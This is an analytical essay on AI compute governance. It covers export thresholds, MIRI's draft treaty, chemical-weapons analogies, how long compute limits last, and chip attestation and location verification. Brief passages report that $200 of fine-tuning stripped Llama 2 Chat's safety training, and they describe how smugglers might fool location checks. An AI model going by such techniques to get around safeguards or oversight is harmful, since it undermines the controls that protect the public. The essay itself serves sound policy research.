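An AI chip multiplies large tables of numbers, whether it is used to forecast a storm, recommend a video or plan a cyberattack. Engineers can change its clock speed, number format and network link speed, but none of these settings corresponds to a particular purpose. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Sastry and colleagues concede this weakness in their comparison with uranium, since enriched uranium has a much narrower range of uses than a capable model.

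People can also cheaply change a model's purpose after training, whereas turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes an enrichment plant. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, after which it answered most harmful requests.

Inspectors may be able to distinguish kinds of computation even if they can't tell what the computation is for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a detailed scheme for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does. A cluster with slow cables could therefore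 run existing models but not train large new ones.

Limiting the speed of connections between chips is the closest proposed equivalent to a limit on uranium enrichment. It would help prevent new capabilities, but it would not stop people from using existing ones, because a cluster with slow connections can run a dangerous model as easily as a harmless one.

### AI chips among all the others

Although AI chips serve many purposes, they are a small share of the world's chips. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022 data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips (those made on a 7-nanometre process or better) and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They concluded that governments could regulate AI chips without regulating phones, cars and laptops.

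The share has grown since. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced silicon wafers in 2025, counting processes from 3 to 5 nanometres. That figure measures wafers rather than chips, and AI chips are very large. An H100 processor covers about 800 square millimetres, while a phone's main processor covers about 100. If the other chips on those wafers were all the size of a phone's, AI chips would be

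(12 / 800) / (12 / 800 + 88 / 100) ≈ 1.7%

of the chips made there. The result is still small, though it isn't strictly comparable with the 2022 estimate.

The same four companies used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Officials who monitored those two inputs would see nearly all data-center AI chips and hardly any other chips.

They would miss gaming cards, which use a cheaper kind of memory. Manufacturers shipped 75.5 million graphics processors for personal computers in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y*, 2026). Most of these are modest units built into ordinary processors. Separate desktop graphics cards, which are much better at AI, accounted for 12.5 million. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026) forecasts that 193 million cards will be in use by 2030.

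Nobody publishes a count of how many of these cards can run AI models, because it depends on the model. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 40 billion weights if each weight takes half a byte. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the fastest gaming card of 2022, has 24 gigabytes and about a third of an H100's peak speed. The RTX 5070, a mid-range card of 2025, has half that memory and about an eighth of an H100's peak speed. If the cards in use in 2030 averaged only a twentieth of an H100's speed, they would add up to nearly 10 million H100-equivalents, half of all the AI compute that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

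That total is spread over millions of homes, so no one could easily gather it for one training run. Sastry and colleagues considered training across many scattered machines infeasible in 2024. They also wrote that nothing fundamental prevents training a model on many gaming cards, and that the loss of efficiency might not deter a determined actor.

### The cost of withholding chips broadly

A country that gives up enrichment loses little because it can buy enriched fuel from several suppliers, but giving up AI chips means losing the computing power they provide.

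Electronics360's *SIA* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, and the consultancy Deloitte expect chips for AI data centers to be worth as much as $1.2 trillion by 2029, over 50% more than all chips sold in 2025. Chips account for more than half the cost of building and operating these data centers, so total spending could approach $2.4 trillion. These figures reflect the industry's hopes for its own sales and don't measure what users would lose without the chips. That loss could be larger than the spending, because people usually value a service above its price, or much smaller if companies are overbuilding.

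Governments have already met resistance to much narrower measures. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped AI chip exports to most countries outside a group of close allies. The cap for a typical country was a total processing score of 790 million through 2027, equal to

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, saying it would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. In April, Washington had also stopped unlicensed sales of a single Nvidia chip, the H20, to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter.

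Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they give no figure. The treaty would cost less than withdrawing chips because people could keep using existing models. But they would lose the improvements from further training, and nobody can measure the value of those improvements in advance.

### Limits on the chip's performance

Export rules restrict chips by speed instead of by use. Since October 2023, a chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more has needed an American licence for sale to China, and slower chips also need one if their speed per unit of area is high enough. The rule covers every leading data-center chip, including the H100, which scores 15,832.

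Manufacturers can design chips to fall just below such a limit. The 2022 rule applied only to fast chips that also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower links, for Chinese customers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The 2023 rule stopped counting link speed, and Nvidia responded with the H20. Its score was only about 15% of an H100's, but its memory was faster, which suited it to running large language models. The US government stopped H20 sales to China in 2025, allowed them again within months, and included a limit on memory speed in its 2026 policy.

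The speed limit also affected people nobody suspected of training dangerous models. The RTX 4090, a video game card, scores about 5,300, so it needed a licence, and Nvidia sold Chinese gamers a slightly slowed version instead. The same rules allowed a chip well suited to running chatbots.

### Limits on the training run

Legislators have mostly preferred to count the operations used to train a model. The table lists the main limits, including MIRI's proposals, with the number of H100s needed to reach each one in 90 days at 30% utilization.

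| Training compute | What happens above it | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty: advance approval and monitoring | 4 |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models. Biden's 2023 order (revoked): reports on biological models | 43 |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty: ban on new training | 430 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act: extra duties for general-purpose models | 4,300 |
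| 10^26 FLOP | Biden's 2023 order (revoked): reports to the government. California's 2025 law: published safety plans and incident reports | 43,000 |

Legislators use these numbers because they need a trigger that works before anyone knows what a model can do. Belfield notes that developers often learn a system's abilities only after training it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add that tests for dangerous abilities cannot rule out failures that nobody thought to test for. They would use compute to trigger a global pause on training, and tests only to adjust that trigger over time.

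The two highest limits affect very few companies. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that buying 10^26 FLOP from a cloud provider would cost at least $100 million. At the price they cite, $5.60 per H100 per hour, and 30% utilization, the same compute would cost over $500 million. No university or small company could use that much by accident. California also reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Belfield expects compliance to cost such companies a small fraction of what they spend on development.

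Limits this high miss many capable models. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both. Specialised models are even more likely to fall below the limits. Sastry and colleagues note that scientists can use protein-folding models with a handful of runs, and that successors might help someone identify new pathogens with little compute. To address this, Biden's order set a limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That limit comes closer than the others to separating uses, but it depends on developers reporting their data honestly, and it would also have covered ordinary medical research.

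European law treats its threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a starting point. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no large-scale risk, and the European Commission can place a model trained with less compute under the same duties. Both decisions need people who can judge a model's abilities, and the threshold was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary at the start.

### MIRI's sixteen-chip line

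Scher and colleagues set their limits low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system and they consider a mistake irreversible. By their count, 50 to 100 existing models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the European threshold.

The approval rule would extend to modest projects, such as the European Commission's example of a small language model, which was trained with more than seven times the 10^22-operation limit. Its developer would have to submit the training code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

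To enforce these limits, the draft treaty requires any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running at 50% utilization and 8-bit precision would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose the figure partly because almost no private individual owns that many. They also doubt that inspectors could find much smaller groups. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to locate, clusters of 1,000 may or may not be, and clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

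The rule would affect few hobbyists but many institutions. One standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200s has a processing score equal to about 18 H100s, so its owner would have to declare it. The draft also counts hardware that can be repurposed for AI, so 48 RTX 4090s in one building, which an animation studio might own, could exceed the threshold. The owner might have to move the machines to a larger data center and use them remotely. The operator would also have to give two weeks' notice before transferring any chips.

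If 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 sat in clusters of 50, there would be 4,000 such sites, on top of the large data centers. By comparison, Scher and colleagues put the number of declared nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring at a little over 700.

Other advocates of a halt say the burden would be slight. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts minimal impact on consumer hardware. It argues that detection would be easy, assuming that training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. The draft treaty's cluster limit is about 6,000 times lower and would be far more intrusive, even if home computers remain exempt.

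The draft would still allow small-scale use. Someone with two H100 servers could run an openly released model without telling anyone, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent this. They want a halt before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because controlling inference would require more invasive measures.

They also provide exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The head of the treaty's technical body would decide what qualified, and the United States and China could each veto the decision. Officials would have to judge each case because no measurement separates good uses from bad ones.

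### Chemicals, schedules and tonnage

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, faced a similar problem, because ordinary factories make and use chemicals that can kill. They defined chemical weapons by purpose, so a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends a permitted use and keeps only types and quantities that fit that use. Officials use three lists, called schedules, to determine which chemicals to watch and at what scale.

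| Group | Example | Civilian use | Main quantity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | A state may hold 1 tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants declare from 1 tonne a year, or less for a few very toxic chemicals |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Plants declare above 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Most of industry | Plants declare above 200 tonnes a year |

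Chips would require an inspection system closer in scale to the Chemical Weapons Convention's than to the IAEA's. About 5,000 chemical sites are open to inspection, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visits some 240 of them a year. A factory that uses a kilogram of phosgene falls below the threshold for inspection, and compute thresholds exempt small users in much the same way. Scher and colleagues take their "challenge inspections", which one state can demand of another at short notice, directly from the convention's text.

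Chemical inspectors can take samples, compare a plant's purchases with its output, and check whether its pipes and ventilation would suit nerve agents. A plant that switched to sarin would need new equipment and would probably leave traces. Chip inspectors would have a harder job, because a cluster can switch from weather forecasting to training a forbidden model within minutes and leave nothing to sample. An occasional visit would therefore prove much less, which is why the MIRI draft calls for continuous monitoring.

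The convention's negotiators supplemented its lists and tonnages with a ban on using any toxic chemical as a weapon, and later attacks showed why this was needed. Chlorine is on no schedule because industry uses far too much of it. When Syria's air force dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns after the country joined the convention in 2013, investigators could still call this a violation. The Novichok nerve agents were added to the schedules only after someone used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. A compute law could likewise use thresholds to decide whom to inspect and separately prohibit harmful conduct at any scale, but that prohibition would mostly allow punishment after the fact.

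### Bargains that sort states instead of uses

Some proposals avoid the problem by deciding which countries may have large numbers of chips. The certificates for importing states in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement follow Article III of the NPT, which forbids parties to export nuclear material or processing equipment unless the recipient accepts safeguards. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" adds shared benefits, much as "Atoms for Peace" offered reactors and training to countries that kept to peaceful uses.

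Belfield would exclude small-scale computing, and thinks a basic registry of chips could start with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). The agreement would catch a "compute haven", his term for a government that lets companies train large models without oversight. It would miss anyone in a certified country who evaded that country's rules. The burden would fall on states that buy many chips but have no AI regulator. Belfield names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries that might resent it, much as some states resent the NPT's division between those allowed nuclear weapons and everyone else.

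The NPT can offer generous access to nuclear power while withholding the bomb because the two are different things. A chip agreement would offer as a reward the same chips it would deny as a precaution, so it depends on the buyer's promise about how the chips will be used.

Nuclear exporters once relied on such promises, with poor results. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in that reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Afterwards, exporters asked for inspections and restricted the most sensitive equipment. A chip exporter can also ask for inspections, but it cannot offer a less sensitive version of the chip that would give the buyer the same benefits.

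Belfield expects states to keep their promises because they will want each new generation of chips, and he thinks older chips go out of date within years or even months. That incentive would work on a country that wanted to train the largest models, but a country content to run existing models could break the agreement and keep using its chips for years.

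## Falling hardware prices and how long a compute limit lasts

States want each new generation of chips because it does more computing for the same money. That improvement also weakens any limit on compute, since an amount that only a few companies can afford this year will be within reach of many others in a few years. Better designs have reduced the plutonium needed for a weapon much more slowly, from about 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb of 1945 to the US Department of Energy's figure of 4 kg today.

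How long a compute limit lasts depends on how quickly chips get cheaper and how quickly developers learn to train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 types of AI chip sold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, the analysts multiplied every chip's processing score, the measure that American export rules use, by the number sold. They then divided the total by what buyers paid:

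performance per dollar = Σ(score × units) / Σ(price × units).

A trend line through the twelve quarters has the compute that a dollar buys rising by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. That rate doubles it every 1.7 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, so the estimate depends somewhat on the method.

Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The price of an existing chip fell much less, from about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Most of the improvement therefore goes to people who can buy the newest chips. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

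Longer series give similar rates. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted trends to Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, using launch prices and weighting each model equally regardless of sales. Speed per dollar rose by 40.8% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% a year in 32-bit arithmetic. Some of the 16-bit gain came from changes Nvidia cannot repeat. It added circuits for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and for matrix multiplication in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which uses data from 2006 to 2021, estimates that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year.

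Spending on the largest models offers a rough cross-check. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. That implies about 43% more compute per dollar each year.

Chips also do more work each year for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues get 55% for Nvidia's fastest chips in 16-bit arithmetic. Inspectors who look for hidden data centers by their power draw will therefore find a given amount of compute harder to detect. After ten years of 40% improvement, hardware doing the work of 4,300 H100s would draw about 190 kilowatts instead of 5.5 megawatts, not much more than the roughly 150 kilowatts used to train BLOOM.

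### Training the same model with fewer operations

Developers also find ways to reach a given level of performance with less computation, through better network designs, training methods and data. People usually call this algorithmic progress and measure it as the factor by which the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls each year.

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with the least training compute, and see how fast that amount fell. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* did this at several levels of ability. The compute fell by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average across the levels, and by a factor of 16 at the median. The method is fragile because the trend at each level is based on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after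 a rival, Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 240-million-fold in a year.

Others fit a statistical model to many systems at once. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They used that scale to estimate algorithmic progress, both with a statistical model and by comparing models directly. The widely used factor of 3 a year comes from a 2024 statistical study.

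Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, collects these estimates and adds its writer's best guess. Some ranges in the table are 80% intervals, some are 95% intervals, and others are spreads between cases.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 statistical study | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | 10 | 2 to 400 |
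| MIRI, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI essay, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Estimates of algorithmic progress based on the price of running models are at the low end. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4.

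A single yearly factor also hides a difference between leaders and followers. A follower can train on the answers of a better model, as in distillation, and the usual figures do not count the compute that went into the better model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities for 3% of its training compute. The leader can't do this because it has no better model to learn from. Compute limits are meant to hold back followers, so the higher estimates may be the right ones for judging those limits.

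But the gains from better algorithms may depend on the size of the training run. The Epoch AI essay describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If much of algorithmic progress consists of methods that help mainly in large runs, the headline figures overstate what someone with a small budget gains from it. The experiments are limited evidence, though, because they went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, ten million times below the European Union's threshold.

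### Working out the shelf life

Suppose that training a model with some ability costs C today and an actor can spend B. If a dollar buys h times more compute each year, and developers need a times fewer operations, then after t years the cost is C / (h × a)^t. The actor can afford the model once the cost has fallen to B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / (ln h + ln a) years.

Suppose C is $100 million, the reported upper figure for training GPT-4, and B is $1 million. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms don't improve, the limit lasts about 13.7 years. It lasts 3.2 years if algorithms also improve threefold a year, and 2.2 years if they improve sixfold.

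The next table uses the measured hardware rate, h = 1.49, with several budgets and rates of algorithmic progress. The columns for 2, 10 and 50 are the bottom, middle and top of the Epoch AI essay's range. Figures are in years.

| Actor's budget | Hardware only | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $1 million | 11.5 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
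| $100,000 | 17.3 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| $10,000 | 23.1 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Uncertainty about hardware hardly matters when algorithms improve quickly. At a = 10, moving from one end of the interval for h to the other changes the $1 million figure only from 1.8 years to 1.6. A smaller budget lengthens the delay only gradually, because each tenfold cut adds the same number of years. A limit that keeps out a company with $10 million for about ten months keeps out a person with $10,000 for less than three and a half years.

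Past costs suggest that the slower rates are realistic. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Hardware and algorithms together cut costs by a factor of 3.8 a year for the image classifier and 3.2 for GPT-3. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes three and a half to four years. Both cases predate 2023, though, and progress may have sped up since.

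The same arithmetic applies to limits stated in chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 in 2024 if algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, a regulator who treats 4,300 missing H100s as serious would have to worry about 480 two years later and about 50 after four. Falling hardware prices would also weaken MIRI's 16-chip line, which few private individuals could afford to cross in 2025. If computing speed per dollar rises 49% a year, the speed that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $9,000 by 2035.

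### Costs outside the formula

Growth in peak speed per dollar overstates what a buyer gains, because Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory speed per dollar rose by only 5% to 8% a year. If training costs followed memory speed instead of arithmetic speed, cheaper hardware alone would take about 60 years, at the 8% rate, to cut the cost of training a model from $100 million to $1 million. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the wait would be 3.9 years, compared with 3.1 if costs followed arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's prices cover only the chips, but large training runs also need networks, power and cooling.

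Newer chips have improved more at running models than in arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing speed grew 2.6-fold. The capacity index accounts for memory and the links between chips.

Many actors also pay more than the average price. Someone who rents chips pays the owner's profit margin, and rents can rise when demand is strong even though each new chip is better value. Export rules raise the price too. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, Nvidia's fastest chip in the American market, offered about 5.2 times as much processing speed per dollar as the H20, the fastest chip Nvidia could sell to China under the 2025 rules. At a = 3, paying 5.2 times as much delays a buyer by ln 5.2 / (ln h + ln a), or about 13 months. After Washington approved H200 sales to China, the gap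 fell to a factor of 2.6 and the delay to about 7 or 8 months. These figures reflect price alone, and the rules also limited how many chips Chinese companies could get.

Growing budgets shorten the wait. If an actor's budget multiplies by g each year, ln g is added to the other two terms in the formula's denominator. An actor whose $1 million budget doubles every year could train the $100 million model in 2.1 years instead of 3.1. The leading companies' budgets are growing faster. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

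Besides the final training run, an actor also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and may not know the best methods. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that algorithmic advances now spread mostly through leaks, employees who change companies, and outsiders who make the same discovery. An outsider's a could therefore be lower than the industry's.

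Released models matter more than any of these because they let an actor skip training. In October 2026, the best model with downloadable weights matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on tests of hacking ability, according to Epoch AI. That lag is shorter than nearly every delay in the table. The formula therefore describes how long an actor takes to train its own model, and a limit on using a model that capable can fail much sooner.

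### Leaders move ahead while old abilities spread

A limit that lasts two or three years may still be useful if the companies and states it protects keep advancing. Pilz and colleagues explain this with two effects of falling costs, adapted from a paper about data, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance each year, which helps the largest spenders as much as anyone.

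One illustration compares a large company, a smaller company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some new ability. As costs fall, the large company becomes able to, then the smaller one, and finally the individual. By then, the large company has abilities that neither of the others can afford.

The shelf-life formula gives the lag between a leader and a follower. At a = 3, if the leader always spends 100 times as much, the follower reaches each new ability 3.1 years later. If the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year and the follower's stays flat, the lag grows by about ten months for every year that the leader advances. In both cases, cheaper compute spreads old abilities without closing the gap in new ones.

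Keeping a lead helps a government that worries about a rival, because a lead matters even when both sides improve. It does much less for a government that worries about a particular harm, since a model that can design a dangerous pathogen is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. Compute limits also do little about specialised models. Training AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, took only about 10^20 FLOP.

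A leader's advantage on a task also shrinks once performance reaches a ceiling, because more spending no longer helps the leader and everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, defenders cannot count on having a better model than the attackers.

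### Using the delay to build defences

Supporters of compute limits can accept that every limit wears out, because even a temporary one could give defenders time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to meet most dangerous abilities first. Governments could require those developers to test for such abilities and share what they find, so that defences are ready before smaller actors catch up. In computer security, for instance, a company with a better model can search widely used software for flaws and get them fixed before weaker models find them. Even if performance reaches a ceiling, defenders could run many more copies than an attacker.

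The plan works only if defenders know what is coming and can move quickly enough. Developers do not always notice what their models can do before releasing them, so part of the delay may pass before anyone starts on a defence. Defences also take different amounts of time to build. A software company can issue a fix in days, but hospitals and factories may take years to install it. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and much of the world waited longer for doses. A delay of 1.7 years would be long enough to develop and approve a vaccine that quickly for a known virus, but nobody can make a vaccine for a pathogen that has not been designed yet.

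Biology is the usual exception even among people who favour this approach. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker one helped to design. They recommend that governments watch for abilities that favour attackers and act early to stop them from spreading. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic about relying on defence, because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. A compute limit is therefore more useful against hacking than against pathogens, since in biology the delay may end with no defence ready.

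### Enrichment also became cheaper

Nuclear nonproliferation survived a large fall in the energy needed to enrich uranium. The American plants of the 1950s used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and takes about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU). Modern centrifuges need about 50. To produce one significant quantity in 90 days, a diffusion plant would draw about 6 megawatts and a centrifuge plant about 125 kilowatts. Chips that improve by 40% a year would match that 48-fold improvement in less than twelve years.

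The shift from diffusion to centrifuges made proliferation easier. Diffusion plants were among the largest buildings in the world, but a centrifuge plant can fit under a mountain, like the one at Fordow in Iran that Western governments revealed in 2009. It is also hard to imagine Khan's network, which sold centrifuge technology, selling diffusion plants. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

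Most people can't get bomb material because no enrichment plant will sell 90% enriched uranium to a stranger, not because of the price. At $150 per SWU, which is within the range of market prices in recent decades, the enrichment work for one bomb would cost about $800,000, plus the cost of the uranium. Many companies and some individuals could pay that. Chip companies sell to most of the world, so cost is a major reason large training runs are rare.

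Only a few producers have had access to advances in enrichment, too. Governments keep centrifuge designs secret and control the parts, so a newcomer usually starts with an old machine. Iran's first model, built from the Khan network's designs, does about 1 SWU a year. Iran would need about 5,400 of them to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb in a year, compared with 54 of the best modern machines. By contrast, AI chip buyers can get the latest design at the market price unless export rules forbid it.

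Above all, the amount of work needed for a bomb has hardly changed. Better centrifuges lower the cost of each SWU, which corresponds to h in the formula, but almost nothing corresponds to a. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kg of uranium, including roughly 50 kg of uranium-235, which is twice the IAEA's significant quantity. Decades of better weapon design have therefore cut the material needed by a factor of two or somewhat more. On most of the estimates above, AI developers make a larger proportional saving in a single year.

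A government that wanted a compute limit to last like a uranium limit would therefore have to slow the research as well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on AI research. If research stopped completely, the $1 million actor in the table would wait 11.5 years for the $100 million model, compared with 1.7 years at a = 10. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if research continued until one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

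Nuclear law has a precedent for restricting research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about making bombs or producing their material is secret from the moment someone creates it. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified a private company's work on enriching uranium with lasers, a method that might need even smaller plants than centrifuges do. Barnett would aim any AI restrictions at work that raises general abilities, and suggests that officials track researchers and interview them regularly. He notes that few people can advance the leading models, so recruiting them might expose a secret state program. But AI researchers have already published many of their methods, and he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He also expects such restrictions to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves, since inspectors would then learn much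 less from tracking people.

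## Mechanisms in the chip that restore control after sale

Restricting research would make a compute limit last longer, but it would not affect chips already sold. Uranium exporters face the same difficulty, because a seller cannot remotely make a stolen shipment useless. A chip, however, runs instructions, so its maker can include some that report its location or disable it. Policy researchers call such functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. They could let a government keep some control over a chip after delivery, when an export licence no longer helps much.

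### Keys and signatures

Most of these mechanisms rely on digital signatures. A signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer can sign any message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key.

Nvidia already builds much of this into its chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the company fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture. At startup, the chip checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The chip can also produce a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running, a process called attestation. Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers who share machines, not to help regulators.

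Attestation could also expose the dummy equipment that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recount the allegations that the accused put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on replica servers that did not work, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then asking powered-on chips for signed replies. Extracting a key from a chip is much harder than copying a sticker.

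### Location by signal delay

To check where a chip is, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply is not an old recording. The server also measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so

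distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within

200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km.

The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables don't run straight and both the network and the chip take time to respond. Each millisecond of this delay adds 100 km to the limit.

In some places, showing that a chip is within 1,000 km of a landmark is enough to rule out China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fiber. Even a radio link at the speed of light would take 17. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. But Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology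 puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond.

A smuggler can easily slow a chip's replies, but this only makes the chip look farther from where it should be. Making a distant chip look close is harder, though Avellar and Grunewald say fast private lines could help a smuggler do this, because the time allowed for a reply has to cover ordinary, slower networks. An intruder who controlled a landmark could also falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near countries where diversion is likely and keeping a registry that ties each chip to a site.

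The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. For $12.5 million, one could buy about twenty servers with eight B200s each.

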